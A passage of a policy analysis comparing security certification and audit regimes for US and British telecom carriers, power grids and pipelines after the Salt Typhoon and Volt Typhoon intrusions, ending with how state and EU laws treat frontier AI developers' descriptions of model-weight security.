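Three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC in February 2025 to cancel the ruling. On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the commissioners voted two to one to cancel it and withdraw the proposal. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) sets out the majority's reasons.

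It argues that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules, so the agency had no power to announce a duty in a ruling and then enforce it directly. It also argues that Section 105 covers what happens within a carrier's switching premises, not its entire network, and that "interception" means capturing a communication as it travels, so the section doesn't cover the theft of stored records.

The second point is the most persuasive. The January ruling called for basic security across the whole company because hackers who enter through an office computer can work their way to a switch. The engineering is sound, but a judge might well ask why Congress mentioned switching premises if it meant to cover the whole company. Gomez, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, replies that section 105 does place a security duty on carriers and that the FCC has authority to implement it.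 She quotes the words about switching premises but doesn't explain how they extend to office computers. No court had to decide the question, because the FCC cancelled the ruling.

The legal argument is a much weaker reason to withdraw the proposal. The majority said that the proper way to implement CALEA was to propose a rule and take comments, then dropped the document that would have started that process. The proposal also relied on laws other than CALEA, so the FCC could have published a narrower version without the disputed interpretation. Gomez says she proposed a bipartisan rulemaking to refine the requirements and her colleagues declined.

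The majority's practical objection was that the ruling was vague, because it gave carriers no guidance on which flaws to fix first, and inflexible, because it imposed the same duty on every carrier regardless of size or risk. The objection has some merit, since no carrier could be sure of meeting a standard like "prevent all unauthorised interception". But the ruling did name default passwords, multi-factor login and known flaws, which are a reasonable place to start after Salt Typhoon. The proposal also allowed some flexibility by letting each company write its own plan, although this might have been a burden for a small radio station.

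The FCC preferred to rely on voluntary commitments. Carriers had agreed to patch faster, review who has access to what, turn off unnecessary outbound connections, hunt for intruders and share more information with one another and the government. These are largely the same kinds of measures that the January ruling was meant to bring about, so the two sides disagreed less about what carriers should do than about whether to require it.

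The commitments are hard to evaluate. The FCC took its description largely from a letter in which the trade associations said that "some" carriers have taken these steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk". The Record asked the FCC which companies had made commitments and what they had promised, but got no answer. If a carrier promises to patch its systems without specifying a number of days, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the promise. Collaboration does have benefits. Machtinger said the companies that worked with the government early had been the most successful at limiting the damage, and a company may be more willing to share embarrassing details with an agency that can't fine it.

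Gomez supports collaboration but argues that "handshake agreements without teeth" won't stop state hackers. She also points out that the majority listed existing security rules for carriers under securities law and state law, which hadn't fixed the flaws Salt Typhoon used. Her claim that the vote left Americans less protected than on the day the intrusions were discovered goes too far, because the certification had never begun and the ruling had been in force for only ten months. The vote mainly removed the chance of an enforceable rule.

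### The certifications the FCC still wants

After taking public comments, the FCC adopted a rule requiring companies that apply to land a submarine cable in the United States to certify that they have created, and will implement and update, cybersecurity and physical security plans. So its objection to the carriers' proposal was not to certified security plans as such. The FCC says the cable rule differs because the agency has clear legal authority over cable licences and aimed the rule at a specific threat. It also has a simple penalty, which is to refuse the licence.

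The FCC has also proposed to exempt some cable applicants from review by the government's security agencies if they meet higher standards. A certification would then be worth a lot of money to an applicant that needs quick approval, so the FCC would have to check such certifications more carefully than ones that bring no reward.

In 2026 the FCC concentrated on keeping Chinese companies out of American networks. It had already barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from providing international service to the United States, but *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the three state-owned firms had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the country. One of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. On 19 November the FCC voted to stop the three carriers from obtaining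 US phone numbers directly, according to BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers*. The ban also covers internet phone companies that use equipment from firms on the FCC's security blacklist, such as Huawei. The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* reports that the FCC was also considering barring the Chinese carriers from connecting to US networks at all.

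HeadTopics' *Fed up with robocalls?* reports that internet phone companies will also have to file new national security certifications before they can get numbers. A statement about ownership or equipment brands is fairly easy to verify from company records and invoices. But these measures would have done little to prevent the documented break-ins, in which hackers exploited flaws in American equipment that American companies owned and ran.

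### The assessments nobody outside can read

AT&T and Verizon each hired Mandiant, a security firm, to assess their networks after the intrusions. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert's Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security*, the companies say Mandiant's work supports their claim to have contained the hackers. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked both companies for the assessments in June 2025. They confirmed that the documents existed but refused to provide them. She then asked Mandiant, which didn't provide them either, apparently because its clients objected.

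In February 2026 she called for a hearing with both chief executives. Neither company had an immediate response when MeriTalk asked about her complaint.

The risk of helping intruders justifies keeping the assessments from the public, but it is a less persuasive reason to refuse a Senate committee, which has an office for handling classified documents. Cantwell's letter to Mandiant also made a more limited request, for a list of recommendations that the carriers had not fully carried out. Even the number of unfinished recommendations and the date of the oldest would help show whether "secure" was a fair description.

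Without such details, the public has only two companies' summaries of reports that they commissioned and control. Mandiant may have found what the companies say it found, or it may have confirmed only that the known hackers had left the systems it examined, which would be a much narrower finding. Debra Jordan, former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that she wasn't convinced carriers would do enough "without a strong verification regime".

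### Two bills

Senator Ron Wyden's *Secure American Communications Act* would make verification compulsory. The FCC would write specific security rules with CISA and the director of national intelligence. Each carrier would test its systems every year against unauthorised interception, including by state hackers, and hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. It would send the FCC the results of both, with a statement signed by its chief executive and security chief that it complies.

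Unlike the withdrawn proposal, this would let the FCC check the signed statement against evidence. But it shares two weaknesses with other regimes. The statement has no qualifier such as "materially", so a carrier with one small gap could not honestly sign it, as under New York's old rule. The carrier also picks and pays its auditor. Congress could fix the first weakness by adding a form for admitting gaps and the second by letting the FCC assign auditors.

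Wyden has argued that Congress could have acted in time to prevent the intrusions if it had known about a report that CISA commissioned in 2022. Bloomberg reviewed the report, and Gallagher says it found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA withheld it for four years, even though the Senate passed the *Telecom Cybersecurity Transparency Act* (2025) to force its release. CISA's secrecy is hard to defend, but Wyden's timetable is optimistic because the hackers had been active since at least 2021. The report also warned about SS7, an old system that phone networks use to route calls and messages between them. Former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in. New standards in 2023 might have shortened the intrusions but couldn't have prevented all of them.

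Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a much less strict bill in September 2026. It would give a group of officials, carriers and experts 18 months to write voluntary best practices, which the group would review every two years (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Carriers could choose to have an independent assessor certify that they follow the practices (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

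Large customers might insist on this certification, but the carriers with the worst networks have the most reason not to seek it. Less than a year earlier, Senator Warner's office (2025) had criticised the FCC's vote, saying that voluntary measures alone had not been enough, so the bill probably reflects what he thinks can pass. Cruz argues that rigid mandates quickly become outdated. That can happen to a list of products or techniques, but a duty to patch known flaws on internet-facing routers would have been as useful in 2018 as in 2026.

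### Dated measures in Britain

Britain had made telecommunications security a legal duty before Salt Typhoon became public. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risk of a security compromise. Regulations in force since October 2022 make that duty more specific, and an official code of practice lists detailed measures with deadlines. The largest providers, those with a relevant turnover of at least £1 billion, had to complete the simplest measures by March 2024 and have until March 2028 to complete the hardest.

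The regulations let a provider take longer than 14 days to apply a security patch only if someone suitably senior makes that decision and records it in writing, with reasons. An inspector can later ask to see those reasons. A provider must also require more than one login factor for accounts that can change its most critical systems, and must run tests that imitate a real attacker without telling its defenders how the tests will work.

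A provider may depart from the code but must explain why if Ofcom, the communications regulator, asks. This gives small or unusual companies some of the flexibility that the FCC's majority wanted, while keeping a standard to compare them with.

In Britain, Ofcom sends providers formal demands for information instead of requiring an annual certification like the one the FCC proposed. A provider commits an offence if it gives an answer it knows to be false or is reckless about whether the answer is true. Ofcom can also interview staff, inspect premises, and order a provider to carry out particular tests or pay for someone else to do so. It can fine a provider up to 10 per cent of its relevant turnover, or up to £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. For a company with a relevant turnover of £5 billion, the 10 per cent maximum is £500 million, far more than replacing old routers would cost.

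Ofcom must report regularly to the government on how well providers are complying with the British rules. Outsiders know a good deal about what those rules require but much less about what providers have done, because Ofcom's public accounts of progress have mostly been general and don't show customers which provider has met which measure by which date.

The 2025 advisory reports activity by the same hackers in Britain, so the Act did not keep them away from the country. This does not show that the Act failed, because the hackers had started by 2021 and the Act's first deadline was in 2024. Comparing British and American victims would also be unreliable, because China may have wanted American phone records more.

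A better comparison would be to scan the internet-facing equipment of the large carriers in both countries every month for the five flaws in the advisory, and publish how many devices still had them and for how long. If British carriers fixed the flaws consistently faster, that would be decent evidence that deadlines and large fines work. The scans would not detect accounts that the hackers had created on routers before the patch arrived.

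## Electricity grids and pipelines

The companies that run the North American power grid and the most critical US pipelines report on their own security, as the phone carriers do, but they also face routine inspections. Their record is some of the best evidence on whether inspection helps against state intruders, although comparing them with the carriers is harder than it looks.

### Which parts of the grid the rules cover

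The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the grid's security standards. They become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in January 2008. Nuclear plants follow their own regulator's cybersecurity rule.

The standards apply to the "bulk electric system". FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains that this generally means equipment that operates at 100 kilovolts or more, and that the law excludes local distribution. If Tarnside were American, most of its substations would fall outside the standards even though it supplies 400,000 homes.

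Within the bulk system, the standards focus on computer systems whose failure or misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes, which normally excludes systems such as an office email server. Operators sort the covered systems by how much harm their loss could cause, using criteria set out in NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022).

| Impact | Typical systems | Duties |
|---|---|---|
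| High | Those in control centres that run large parts of the grid | The fullest set, some of it applied device by device |
| Medium | Those in smaller control centres and major substations, or able to stop 1,500 megawatts of generation | Many of the same duties |
| Low | Everything else in the bulk system | A security plan for each site or group of sites, covering five subjects |

The five subjects are staff awareness, physical access, electronic access, incident response, and the laptops and memory sticks workers bring in. An operator with only low-impact systems doesn't have to keep a list of its individual devices.

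Sorting systems by impact gives operators a reason to redesign their networks. A power station with two 800-megawatt units on one control network has a medium-impact system, because an intruder could stop all 1,600 megawatts at once. If the operator splits the network in two, each half controls 800 megawatts and drops to low impact. NERC says many operators did this and considers it a success. Splitting the network limits the damage from a single intrusion, but both halves then face lighter security requirements, and an intruder who steals a password that works on both can still stop the whole station.

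NERC accepts that the same problem exists across the grid. The grid can survive losing any one low-impact site, but an attacker who controlled many of them could cause a much larger failure. Yet in 2022 operators didn't have to authenticate remote users before letting them into a low-impact network.

FERC approved a remedy in March 2026, more than three years after NERC's reviewers recommended it. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) requires operators to authenticate remote users of low-impact systems, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that it requires operators to detect intruders but sets no deadline for responding. FERC replied that operators already need a response plan, and encouraged NERC to include timelines in future guidance. The objection seems right,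 since detecting an intruder is of little use if the operator can wait days to respond.

The standard also does not require a second login factor. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) recommends making one mandatory and says that "the bulk" of the technology running the grid now lies outside the medium and high categories. Solar and wind farms have added to that share, because many small sites can replace one large power station without any of them crossing a threshold.

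### How the grid's regulators check

NERC delegates most of the checking to six regional bodies, which combine several methods:

- In a self-certification, an operator states whether it complied with the requirements that the regional body has selected, and may have to supply evidence.
- In a self-report, an operator discloses a violation that it has found.
- In a scheduled audit, inspectors examine records and question staff. Operators with the most important control duties have one at least every three years, and others less often if they pose less risk.
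- In a spot check, inspectors look at a few requirements, sometimes to verify a self-certification or follow up an incident.

Each operator must also name a senior manager with overall responsibility for the standards. That manager is accountable, like Tarnside's chief operating officer, but operators make no single annual statement covering everything. The new low-impact standard requires no filing. Operators keep the evidence, which FERC says auditors rely on to judge compliance.

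Audits make the self-reports more useful. One operator found ten violations while preparing for an audit and reported them itself, according to NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019). An operator that expects an audit has good reason to look for violations, and regulators usually treat it more leniently if it reports them first. New York's financial companies have less reason to use their acknowledgment form because an audit is less certain.

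### The $10 million penalty

In January 2019, NERC asked FERC to approve a $10 million settlement over 127 violations of the grid's security standards (Energy Policy Update, 2019). It was the largest penalty for such violations at the time. The public version omits the company's name, but SecurityWeek notes that E&E News and *The Wall Street Journal* identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest US power companies.

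NERC rated 13 of the violations serious and the rest minimal or moderate. The violations ran from 2015 to 2018 and involved both physical and computer security. In one, the companies took longer than the 24 hours allowed to cancel eight people's access to a protected area after their employment ended, according to a passage of the notice quoted by Mabee, who campaigns for more disclosure. WSOC-TV reports that NERC concluded the violations together posed a serious risk, partly because many were long-lasting or repeated.

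The settlement works out at about $79,000 per violation, while the law allows fines of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. If the company was Duke, which had revenue of about $24.5 billion in 2018, the $10 million settlement equalled roughly three and a half hours of revenue. It was still large for the sector. Another group of companies settled for $775,000 that June, according to a second NERC *Notice of Penalty* (2019).

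Mabee argues that investors, customers and Congress need to know which companies repeatedly break the rules. The usual objection is that naming a company with weak defences helps attackers, but this is a good reason for secrecy only until the company has closed the gaps. Since 2020, the regulators have instead kept filings on these violations entirely confidential, so the public no longer sees even redacted versions.

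### What recent audits find

FERC also audits a few operators itself each year. Its staff question employees, watch them demonstrate their procedures and inspect equipment on site. In fiscal 2025, as in the year before, FERC found that most of the audited operators' security measures met the mandatory requirements, but it also found some potential violations.

Several of the failures found in the 2025 FERC audits involved contractors. One operator had hired a firm to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the firm didn't, and the firewall went on allowing unneeded connections. Another relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. A third had handed most of its compliance programme to an outside firm without checking the work. An officer at any of these companies might honestly have signed a statement that the work was being done.

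Some operators had also put control centres in the wrong category because they didn't count small generators connected to local networks. The auditors had seen operators with more than 500 of these generators, totalling more than 1,700 megavolt-amperes, roughly the output of a large power station. An operator that puts a control centre in too low a category can follow every rule for that category and still leave the centre without the protection it needs. Self-certification would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the operator would be answering questions about the wrong duties.

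The audits also found a violation that may not have been a security weakness. One operator used a cloud service for a second login factor for remote access to protected equipment. The operator couldn't show that it complied with the standards, partly because it had no written security agreement with the provider, and partly because the standards were written before operators used the cloud. Dropping the service without replacing it might have made the operator more compliant but less secure.

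FERC doesn't publish how many operators it audited or what share of them had each problem. It is encouraging that "most" procedures passed, but this doesn't show whether the grid's security is improving, and a few large failures matter more to an intruder than a high pass rate.

### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines and on reviews that companies could decline. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk to a single employee in 2014. It also found that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had told TSA they had no critical facilities, which was easy to do because TSA defined such facilities vaguely.

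In May 2021 criminals got into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They used the password to an old remote-access account that had no second login factor. Colonial shut the pipeline for several days to stop the attack from spreading, drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been trying to arrange a voluntary review of Colonial's security, but the review hadn't taken place.

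Within weeks, TSA required critical pipeline companies to report incidents, name a security coordinator who was always available, and compare their practices with the guidelines. A second directive in July 2021 imposed specific technical measures with tight deadlines. Companies complained that TSA had written these measures as if for office computers, which an operator can patch overnight. Restarting a controller that regulates pipeline pressure may require stopping the flow of fuel.

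In July 2022 TSA replaced most of the detailed instructions with required results. For example, a pipeline must be able to keep running safely if intruders take over the office network. Each company sends TSA an implementation plan for achieving these results, and once TSA approves the plan, inspectors can hold the company to it. PubKGroup's *TSA Transitions To Results-Based Approach in Revised Pipeline Cybersecurity Directive* attributes the change to industry feedback.

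The July 2023 version (TSA, 2023) added more checks. Companies must assess part of their plan each year, covering all of it within three years, and report the results to TSA. They must also test at least two objectives of their incident response plans annually, according to SecurityWeek.

This arrangement avoids a weakness of Australia's programmes, in which the board approves the plan and the regulator may never read it. A pipeline company can't give itself 180 days to patch an exposed router without TSA seeing the figure before it approves the plan. But TSA can review every plan only because it has designated roughly a hundred critical operators. NERC's standards apply to 1,673 US organisations, and reviewing that many plans would probably take years, as it did for the meat and poultry plants that Coglianese and Lazer studied.

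TSA had early problems checking whether companies were carrying out the 2021 directives, and in 2023 the homeland security department's inspector general called on it to track this more carefully. A few specialists can approve a plan from an office, but checking that a company follows the plan requires inspectors who understand industrial equipment, and TSA has had to compete with the companies to hire them.

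### The permanent rule that hasn't arrived

TSA's directives are emergency measures that last about a year, and a government board must ratify them. DHS (2025) records the board's approval of the 2024 versions, more than three years after the Colonial attack. Repeated renewal lets TSA revise the requirements quickly, but a company considering a five-year rebuild of its control network can't be sure the requirements will still apply when the work is finished.

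In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent replacement, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (TSA 2024), which would require certain pipeline and rail companies to maintain a cybersecurity programme with an approved plan and regular assessments. Some bus companies would only have to report incidents. The people who run a company's programme could not assess it, but the company could use its own staff from another department, so most assessments would remain self-assessments.

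Livesay (2024), in *TSA official*, reports that companies' worries about how the government handles sensitive information helped shape what they would have to submit. The worry was reasonable, since in January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments, although CISA found no evidence that they took any. If inspectors read the most sensitive documents at each company's offices, a single break-in at TSA won't expose every pipeline's weaknesses, but the inspectors will spend more time travelling.

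Comments on TSA's proposed cyber risk management rule were due by 5 February 2025, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Deadline to Comment on TSA Proposed Rule on Enhancing Cyber Risk Management*. TSA doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* contrasts the proposal with the Coast Guard's final rule for ships and ports. Critical pipeline companies must still submit their cybersecurity plans for approval, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026).

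### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that has broken into American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. US agencies said in February 2024 that it had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Unlike Salt Typhoon, it seems to be preparing to disrupt services if the United States and China come into conflict. It mostly uses stolen logins and tools already installed on the victim's computers, so its activity is hard to distinguish from an administrator's routine work.

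The best-documented victim on the grid is a very small utility, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments. It serves two towns in Massachusetts, according to Dragos (2025), a security company that helped the utility and whose case study also promotes its product. The intruders entered in February 2023, and CyberInsider reports that the FBI alerted the utility in late November that year.

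SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* says the intruders stole information about the systems that run the physical equipment. There are slightly fewer than 300 days between the start of February and Thanksgiving, so the 300 days presumably include some time after the warning.

According to MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article, the intruders got in through a firewall flaw that had been public for about a year, but they didn't reach the control network because the utility had separated its networks. A patching deadline would have closed the flaw. The separation limited the damage even though nobody at the utility had noticed the intruders.

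It isn't publicly known whether NERC's standards covered any of Littleton's equipment. A small local distributor would normally have little or nothing in the bulk system, and the intruders were in a part of the network that the standards mostly don't cover, even at much larger companies. Volt Typhoon could therefore remain in the office network of an operator that passes every audit, reading engineering drawings and waiting for a chance to move into the control systems.

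In June 2025 FERC approved a standard that requires operators to watch for suspicious activity inside their most important control networks, not only at the edge. According to Inside Privacy, the standard covers high-impact systems and some medium-impact ones. It should help against an intruder who uses ordinary tools, but it doesn't cover low-impact sites or, for the most part, offices.

Press reports in December 2023 listed at least one oil and gas pipeline among the group's victims, along with a water utility in Hawaii and a West Coast port. The reports didn't name the pipeline company, so outsiders can't tell whether TSA had designated it as critical or whether the intruders got in before TSA issued the directives.

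### Do inspected sectors fare better?

Large grid operators appear to have a better security record than phone carriers, but the grid's standards may not be the reason. Salt Typhoon got deep into several American phone carriers, whose certifications nobody routinely inspected. There is no comparable public list of breached large grid operators, and US authorities have never blamed a blackout on hackers. The same was true before the grid's standards existed, however, and three other differences between the sectors could produce the same pattern.

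The most important factor is which systems the NERC standards cover. The Littleton case is poor evidence of whether inspection works, because inspectors probably had no reason to visit. The control network stayed safe, but the utility may have separated its networks without any rule requiring it to. Judging the standards would require knowing which intrusions reached covered systems, and the government hasn't published that information.

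Reporting duties can make a well-run sector look worse. In a hypothetical case, state hackers enter 20 of 100 inspected operators and 40 of 100 uninspected ones. If the inspected operators detect and report half their intrusions and the others report a tenth, the public hears of ten intrusions at inspected operators and four at uninspected ones. The inspected operators then appear to be breached more than twice as often, although they are actually breached half as often. Secrecy can have the opposite effect, and regulators now keep the grid's violations confidential.

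Intruders also choose targets to suit their goals. China wanted phone records, which only phone companies had. A group preparing for war has good reason to stay quiet until the war starts, so we can infer little from the absence of blackouts about how many grid operators it has entered. The networks also differ, because a phone company has to exchange traffic with the rest of the world, while a power company can cut its control network off from almost everything.

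A fairer test would compare similar sites inside the grid. Substations just above the line between low and medium impact are subject to much heavier duties than those just below it, but are otherwise similar. Government specialists could search a random sample of both for intruders, using the same methods and time. If they found far fewer intruders in the medium-impact substations, that would be good evidence that the heavier duties work. Substations would suit this test better than power stations, because an operator can split a power station's control network to stay below the threshold but can't easily rebuild a transmission line.

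The evidence so far shows only that audits find unfinished work, categorization errors and neglected contractors that a signed statement could easily miss, and that the prospect of an audit makes some operators look for problems and report them. This probably makes intrusions harder, and it may do more to contain them than to prevent them. The survey that Slay cites also suggests this, since regulated industrial sites had about as many incidents as other sites but half the losses.

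Inspecting one sector also doesn't protect it from weaknesses in another. Grid operators often send readings and commands over lines leased from phone companies. NERC warns that many of these messages travel unencrypted, on links that its current standard for control-centre communications doesn't cover. It cites Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against phone companies, as a reason to fix this. Until operators encrypt those links, a power company could pass its audit and still be sending commands to its substations through a network that the hackers have entered.

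## What the law asks frontier developers to state about security

As of December 2026, a frontier developer covered by the main American and European AI laws usually describes its security practices in its own words, and the government can penalise it if the description is false or the company doesn't follow it. None of these laws requires an officer of the developer to sign a yearly statement that the company's model weights are secure.

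Three US states have passed such laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 adds a required annual audit from 2028. In the EU, the AI Act creates the legal duty and a code of practice explains how developers can meet it. Congress has approached the issue through defence contracts, in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act and in a bill, S. 5601. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but the table includes it because it specified which company officer had to sign.

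| Instrument | What the developer states about security | Who signs | Who checks | How often | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | How it approaches securing unreleased weights | No named officer | The Attorney General can sue | Yearly review | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, "in detail" | No named officer | A new office in the financial regulator; the Attorney General can sue | Yearly review | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
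| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | How it approaches securing unreleased weights | The lead auditor | An auditor the developer hires; the Attorney General can sue | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Which attackers it plans for, and how its measures stop them | No named officer | The EU's AI Office | With each new model, plus updates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
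| Section 1513 (enacted, not yet applied) | Depends on a framework the Pentagon must write | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None of its own |
| S. 5601 (proposed) | Staff vetting, access controls and measures against theft of weights | Undecided | The defence secretary receives the reports | With each bid, then every 90 days | None reported |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | That it complied, and how the signatory checked | The chief technology officer or someone more senior | An outside auditor and the Attorney General | Yearly | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |

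### A description in the developer's own words

Most of SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects, such as how it decides whether a model is dangerous. The seventh subject in AGORA's copy of the statute is how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

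Fellbank AI could write, "We protect unreleased weights with encryption, access controls and monitoring, in line with industry best practice." A court might find this inadequate, but the statute sets no minimum level of detail. A reader would not learn which attackers Fellbank had in mind, how many people could access the weights, or when anyone last tested the defences.

The statute doesn't define "unreleased" either. It probably covers weights that the company hasn't made public, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. But a lawyer could argue that Fellbank released its best model by selling access to it, in which case the description wouldn't have to cover the weights most worth stealing.

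A developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework. This gives the framework some force but also gives developers a reason to promise little. If Fellbank promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights, one missed approval breaks the promise, but if it promises only "appropriate approvals", the Attorney General has to argue that the approvals it got were not appropriate. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a promise.

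The developer may also redact the framework to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The exception is reasonable because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. But under a law based on publication, the public is likely to learn less about security than about most of the other subjects.

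SB 53 relies partly on employees to expose false statements. It bars retaliation against staff who report a violation, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Those who sue successfully can recover their lawyers' fees, but unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 offers them no share of the penalty. A network engineer who notices an unprotected copy of the weights might not be protected by SB 53, although California's general whistleblower law could still cover her.

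### New York and its financial regulator

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's section on weights is nearly identical to California's, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subject (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). That requirement would make Fellbank's one sentence much harder to defend in New York.

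The more important difference is who administers the law. New York chose a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already requires two senior executives at each bank to sign a yearly cybersecurity filing. The RAISE Act does not require an equivalent signature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it might be able to add a signature requirement by regulation. A developer would probably object that a signed certification is more than a reporting requirement, so the department would be safer asking the legislature for explicit authority.

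New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contact details and owners, but includes nothing about how the company protects its model weights. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, which could reveal a foreign state's investment. A publicly traded company must list only those who own at least half, so the list would usually be empty.

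The original RAISE bill would also have made large developers hire outside auditors. MultiState reports that lawmakers removed this before the bill passed.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois brought back the independent audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work.

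Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor therefore checks only whether Fellbank wrote a framework, published it and followed it. If the framework promises only basic security, the auditor can find that Fellbank "substantially complied" even if a capable criminal could still steal the model weights.

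The audit could still be useful. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior people responsible for them enough power. That assessment should report a security chief who has no budget and can't stop a launch. The auditor must also list and explain any material deviations from the law. Illinois does require someone to sign the report and certify the results, but that person is the lead auditor, an outsider hired by the company.

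The weakest part is access to the report. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask to see more, the law again gives them access "with redactions", and cybersecurity is one of the permitted reasons for redacting. The officials could therefore be unable to read the pages on weight security. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to have some, but the audit provisions don't clearly require a developer to provide one.

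Developers can also forbid auditors to take notes, copy documents or remove anything from the building. These precautions make sense when a nation-state may be trying to steal the auditor's files, but they leave the auditor with little to show anyone re-checking the work. Illinois also has no scheme for re-checks.

The penalty for skipping the audit is also low. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit that could catch carelessness and ignored policies would cost $1 million or more. Illinois fines a first violation at most $1 million, so a developer could save money by refusing the audit once. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations. A refusal would also be public, and the embarrassment would probably matter more to a large company than either fine.

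Developers have until 2028 to prepare, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest a trial audit before then in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. This is good advice because a developer that finds an unprotected copy of its weights in the trial can move it before an auditor has to report it.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, two months after Illinois acted, Governor Newsom signed two California laws about auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

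SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. A designated auditor may charge the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending auditors, in which it considers their cybersecurity lapses, conflicts of interest and misleading reports. It's sensible to judge auditors' security too, because an auditor who checks the security of model weights learns exactly where the weights are.

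An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish both minimum and more advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency instead identifies existing standards and writes the criteria for auditors. Working groups that must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies advise the agency.

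The main incentive to use a designated auditor is legal. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A developer that expects lawsuits might well pay for such an audit, but one that mainly fears a quiet theft has less reason to, because people harmed by a stolen model may never trace the harm to the company that lost it.

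The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give the company a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The auditor also can't negotiate for a job at the company during the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

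Illinois requires audits starting in January 2028, when California's criteria will only just be due and its register may still be a year away. The first compulsory audits of frontier developers may therefore come from firms that neither state has vetted. Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but no official has to check either condition before the developer hires the firm.

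### A theft that nobody has to report

Suppose Fellbank discovers in March that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of its newest model. The thief hasn't used them yet, and nobody has been hurt. Fellbank probably doesn't have to report the theft under any of the three states' incident rules.

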